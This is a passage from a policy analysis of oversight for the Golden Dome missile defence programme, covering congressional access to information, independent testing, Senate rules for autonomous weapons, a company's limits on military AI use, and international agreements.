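In November 2026 Hegseth issued a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the corrected version that followed. The memo could affect some of Golden Dome's weapons, since Guetlein told senators in April that the system is meant to stop drones, among other threats.

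Officials must treat delay as an operational risk and reuse earlier test data where they can, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. They must record their reasons for refusing a request. If they do not act within 30 days, the applicant notifies Hegseth's office. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

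These rules are sensible for a jammer that several bases want to buy, but they would be risky for a learned model, because engineers could treat retraining as a routine update even when it had changed how the model classifies aircraft. The rules' effectiveness would depend largely on who decides what counts as a material change.

Since September 2026, the Pentagon has required developers to treat code written with AI as unverified and to have a person review and approve any AI-written change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. The review might catch a mistake like the partial repair to Patriot's clock, but it would not show whether a correctly written program can recognise a decoy.

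### What Congress has asked for and not received

When Congress gave Golden Dome its first large grant in 2025, it required the administration to supply budget data. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Budget Data Still Lacking, Impeding Oversight, Appropriators Say* reports that House and Senate negotiators on the 2026 defence spending bill complained that a continued lack of budgetary and other information impaired their oversight. The Pentagon also refused to brief the Congressional Budget Office, and Guetlein then criticised the office's estimate for describing the wrong system.

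Senator Deb Fischer, a Golden Dome supporter and the Republican chair of the Senate subcommittee on strategic forces, said in September that Congress needed "better information", according to Defense Daily's *Fischer Says Golden Dome Boosters Need To Increase Capitol Hill Support*. She thought CBO's cost estimate was unrealistic, but blamed the lack of a clear understanding of the planned defence. Her explanation is fairer than Guetlein's, because CBO could not have priced a design it was not allowed to see.

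Senator Angus King asked which places Golden Dome would protect at two public hearings of Fischer's subcommittee. In April, he asked whether it would cover places such as rural Montana or only the capital and large cities. Guetlein answered that it was designed to protect "the entire homeland", including Alaska and Hawaii, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript. In September, King put much the same question to outside experts and CBO's David Mosher. They described ways of protecting some places before others. Thomas Karako of CSIS pointed to a list of priority sites kept by US Northern Command, MeriTalk reported.

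These answers are compatible if Guetlein meant the finished system and the witnesses meant the earlier stages. But a senator could have left the April hearing believing that the whole country would be protected in 2028, because Guetlein had promised an "operational capability" by that summer. Congress could require him to state which areas each stage would protect, and against which attacks. He could give the list of sites in a closed session and publish a general description.

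The Pentagon's best reason for withholding information is secrecy, which justifies keeping sensor ranges and interceptor numbers from the public but not from people cleared to see them. Fischer has discussed Golden Dome with Guetlein in classified settings, so some members of Congress know far more than the public does. But few of them have the staff to check a simulation or question a test plan, so it matters whether CBO, GAO and DOT&E also have access.

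Companies could also provide information, particularly the consortium writing the command software. Late in 2026 Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House about requests from Congress and to work with it on those requests, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. Committees can still issue subpoenas, but a company that depends on government contracts may become more cautious about answering voluntarily.

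The dispute will probably sharpen in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. They have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, including contracts and investments from the first two years of Trump's term, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). They can hold hearings and attach conditions to funding, but they would normally need Trump's signature to change the law.

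### Funding through regular appropriations

King objects to the source of Golden Dome's money as well as to the secrecy. He told the April hearing that about a quarter of the proposed defence budget was in a reconciliation "slush fund", outside the usual work of the appropriations and armed services committees. Marc Berkowitz, the assistant secretary for space policy, said the administration wanted flexibility and speed. He called the money a one-time request, but King replied that this was the second year in a row.

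Fischer, who supports the programme and the larger defence budget, also wants regular appropriations. She argued that hearings and recorded votes would build support for Golden Dome that could survive a change of administration. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) similarly argues for steady yearly increases over "one-time infusions of cash alone". MeriTalk reported that the committee's bill includes an additional $170 million for missile defence software and integration.

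Yearly funding would give Congress a regular occasion to ask for test results and to withhold money for a component that had failed, though it would not by itself ensure that testing took place. It would also make funding less certain, since Congress often passes its spending bills late. In August, Guetlein mentioned the possibility that the services might continue to pay for parts of Golden Dome from their own budgets if the large grant does not come. Congress could then see each part more clearly but might find it harder to follow the whole program. The 2027 bill had not become law by early December.

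### Which programmes should the testing office cover?

Along with its June 2026 findings on DOT&E, GAO raised several questions for Congress but made no formal recommendations. The first was whether the law should require DOT&E to oversee, "in some form", middle-tier programmes and others that are not major programmes, such as classified ones. DOT&E can currently choose whether to put these programmes on its oversight list.

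This change could matter for Golden Dome, which will probably combine more than a hundred programmes. If a middle-tier satellite supplies the track that an interceptor follows, a fault in the satellite can cause the interceptor to miss, however well it did in its own tests.

The change would require more staff. In early 2026 DOT&E had 45 civilian posts, and its last reported list had 173 programmes. Adding the 95 or so middle-tier efforts not already on it would bring the total to about 268. At the office's old workload of two or three programmes per post, it would need roughly 90 to 135 posts, compared with 106 filled before the cuts. If Congress adds the programmes without more posts, each programme will get less attention.

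Congress could adopt a narrower, less costly rule that requires oversight of a middle-tier or classified programme only if the programme exceeds the usual cost thresholds or a larger system depends on it. For Golden Dome, it could also require one operational test plan, approved by DOT&E, for the whole chain from detection to intercept. The services could then test small components themselves, while an independent tester checked the connections between them.

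GAO also asked whether the director has enough authority over staffing and senior posts, and whether the office needs its own store of test data and more secure rooms. Officials cannot check a classified programme without a secure place to read its documents. Defense News reports that the reorganisation abolished the directorate that covered missile defence, networks and space, and created a smaller space unit. The office's director told GAO that he was trying to turn the deputies' roles into more senior supervisory posts.

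Warren and her colleagues want Hegseth to reverse the cuts altogether, which would be the quickest way to regain capacity if former staff were willing to return. They also noted in August that the Pentagon had not addressed any of the 13 recommendations in GAO's earlier report on testing policy.

### The Senate's rules for autonomous weapons

The broadest new rules are in the Senate's draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act, which the Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June. They largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the committee's Republican majority included them in the main text. The committee supports military AI and wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of it. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, so a Secretary of Defense could no longer abolish it by issuing a new directive.

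Liang describes several requirements that would matter to a missile defence, if the final definitions cover it.

| Requirement | What it could catch | Where it would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Keep records of the data and logic behind each target | The reason for a mistaken shot, as in the Tornado's case | A learned model's records may not explain its choice |
| Let operators supervise, intervene and take manual control | A second shot at a friendly aircraft | A boost-phase shot may leave no time to intervene |
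| Test in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries | Software that fails when the decoys change | Testers still have to guess what an enemy will invent |
| Collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place | A fault shared by many ships, such as the friend-or-foe problem before the Gettysburg incident | Crews have to notice and report the fault |

DOT&E would be responsible for the third requirement, so the committee would be giving the office important new work in the same year that the Pentagon proposed cutting most of the office's budget. Without that money, DOT&E could end up only checking the services' paperwork.

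Collecting reports of near misses may be the most useful proposal for the effort it requires. A homeland defence system might never fire at an ICBM, but its software will often misclassify objects. If crews at every site report these mistakes, engineers can find a pattern before the software causes an accident. Reporting would add some work for crews but would not delay any weapon.

The committee would also ban AI and autonomous systems from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The ban would not cover ordinary interceptors, which carry no nuclear warhead, or the warning software that might mislead the people making that decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would also ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the committee left that provision out. Another section, from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon study whether AI erodes essential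 military skills. That matters for crews who might have to take over from a system that normally runs itself.

How much these measures apply to missile defence depends on the exemption for supervised local defences. If Congress writes the existing review process into law unchanged, Patriot and Aegis will probably remain exempt from senior review, and officials may argue that more of Golden Dome should be exempt too. Congress could prevent this by defining "local defence" narrowly and requiring a review whenever a learned model replaces the written rules in an exempt system.

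The House version, which its committee approved on 5 June, would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but it leaves the details to the department. Neither version had become law by early December. In mid-November Senator Tim Kaine expected negotiators to settle the authorisation act at the same time as the spending bill, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

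### Proof before commitment

GAO's advice to start with mature technology would also apply to the Missile Defense Agency's next homeland interceptor. General Collins told the April hearing that the interceptor would complete its main design review at the end of 2026 and then move into manufacturing and testing, with a first flight test in 2029. He reported no major open problems in the design, although engineers were finding some problems in the rocket motor, the guidance sensors and other parts. The agency will therefore spend years on manufacturing before the first flight test.

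Guetlein told the same hearing that if any part of Golden Dome could not be delivered on time, he had ways to switch to a different technology. This is a useful safeguard against delay, and it would be stronger if he also promised to drop any part that arrived on time but failed its tests.

A stricter proposal is to require a weapon to pass certain tests before anyone relies on it. Mineiro, who supports Golden Dome, wants rigorous tests of the whole chain, and the Senate's draft would require testers to establish that autonomous systems work as expected. The objection is that such requirements would delay fielding. If Congress demanded ten successful intercepts by each new type of interceptor, and the agency managed two tests a year, meeting the requirement would take five years. An enemy might attack in that time, and after three tests the defence might already have been good enough to stop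 a single simple missile.

Congress could reduce the delay by setting different requirements for different uses. It could let commanders use a partly tested system against a few missiles if a person approved each shot and the president had a written warning about the system's limits. It could require much stronger evidence before commanders switch on an automatic mode, and engineers could gather much of that evidence from live sensors after the system was in service. An emergency waiver would be reasonable if the Secretary of Defense had to explain it to Congress within days.

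### Does the programme office already test enough?

Guetlein said in April that his office had a testing strategy leading to the summer of 2028. Hegseth has placed the Missile Defense Agency under Guetlein's operational control for integration, testing and the move into service. Collins is both the agency's director and one of Guetlein's deputies. The agency has unmatched experience of missile defence tests, so it will probably find many faults quickly under this arrangement.

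Collins also described how the agency learns from combat. During the recent fighting in the Middle East, its staff analysed data from every weapon each day, and crews sometimes changed their tactics within a day of a change by the enemy. The agency has sent hundreds of software updates to Aegis, THAAD and C2BMC over two years. Those defences would have been worse if an outside office had insisted on months of paperwork before each update.

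This supports good developmental testing and quick repairs, but somebody outside Guetlein's chain of command still needs to judge the system, because the people who run his tests also have to help him meet his deadline. Old test results may also no longer apply after hundreds of updates. Collins acknowledged that his agency might be "a little thin" in some skills, particularly as it moves into areas like artificial intelligence and machine learning, so independent testers with those skills would be useful to the agency as well as to Congress.

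### Limits set by AI companies

A company that supplies an AI model can also limit its use. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

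Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in March that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had included an argument about autonomy in the Golden Dome missile defence system. He gave the example of a hypersonic missile that left only about 90 seconds to respond. Anthropic said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence, but objected that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons in general.

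Michael's example strongly supports automation but gives little reason to use a general-purpose language model, because specialised software can track a missile and assign an interceptor much faster and more predictably. A language model is more likely to help with planning, writing code or summarising information for a commander, and Anthropic's limits would probably affect little of that work.

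Limits set by companies are a poor substitute for public rules. A company may know better than the Pentagon where its model fails, and its refusal can alert Congress to a problem. But voters did not choose the company, and it may not be able to see how the military uses its model on a classified network. The Pentagon can also turn to a competitor with fewer conditions. The dispute has had some effect on Congress, since Liang attributes the Senate's interest in new rules partly to unease about the Pentagon's changes to its AI policy.

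### What other countries could agree to

International rules on military AI are mostly voluntary. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 governments have endorsed, though not China or Russia. The endorsing governments promise, among other things, to test systems for clearly defined uses and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These promises largely match existing American policy, so they would add few new checks to Golden Dome and delay it little.

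Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, but have not agreed a treaty. The General Assembly backed further work by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024, but the Geneva group decides by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. A treaty might well not restrict missile defence. The International Committee of the Red Cross, one of the main advocates of binding rules, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest. The ban would probably not cover Patriot, which follows written rules. A system that used a learned model would be harder to justify if its operators could not predict which objects it would attack.

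Launch notification is a more modest and more directly useful measure. Washington and Moscow signed a notification agreement in 1988. Under the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, more than 140 countries have agreed to exchange notices of space launches, but China has not joined. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a centre in Moscow to share warning data, but it never opened.

Governments could extend these notices to tests of interceptors and make sure the notices reach the crews and software that decide whether to fire. This would cost very little. An attacker could send a false notice to disguise a real launch, so the defence should treat a notice as one piece of evidence and still check where the rocket is going.

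Limits on space-based interceptors would reassure rivals more but are much harder to agree on. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned these interceptors while it was in force. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional interceptors. Since 2008, Russia and China have proposed a ban on all weapons in space. American governments have objected that nobody could verify the ban and that it would still allow missiles fired from the ground at satellites.

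Limits on software are harder to verify than limits on hardware. Fujimoto and Benz cite the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Two Soviet missiles, one banned and one allowed, looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No such instrument could show that a computer's automatic mode is off or will stay off. Fujimoto and Benz therefore see a place for confidence-building measures, in which governments share information without accepting fixed limits. The United States could, for example, explain when it would allow automatic fire and invite foreign observers to an interceptor test, though rivals would have to trust its account of the software.

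A numerical ceiling on orbiting interceptors would be easier to check, because other countries can track satellites, even if they cannot always tell what each one carries. The American Physical Society estimated that stopping one solid-fuelled North Korean missile would take 1,600 interceptors. That many would probably stop only one or two Russian missiles launched together, so Russia could accept a ceiling at that level if it trusted the United States not to build more. But 1,600 would be enough only if the interceptors were fired automatically. Giving people 30 seconds to decide would more than double the number needed, so a low ceiling would give the United States another reason to leave people out of the decision.
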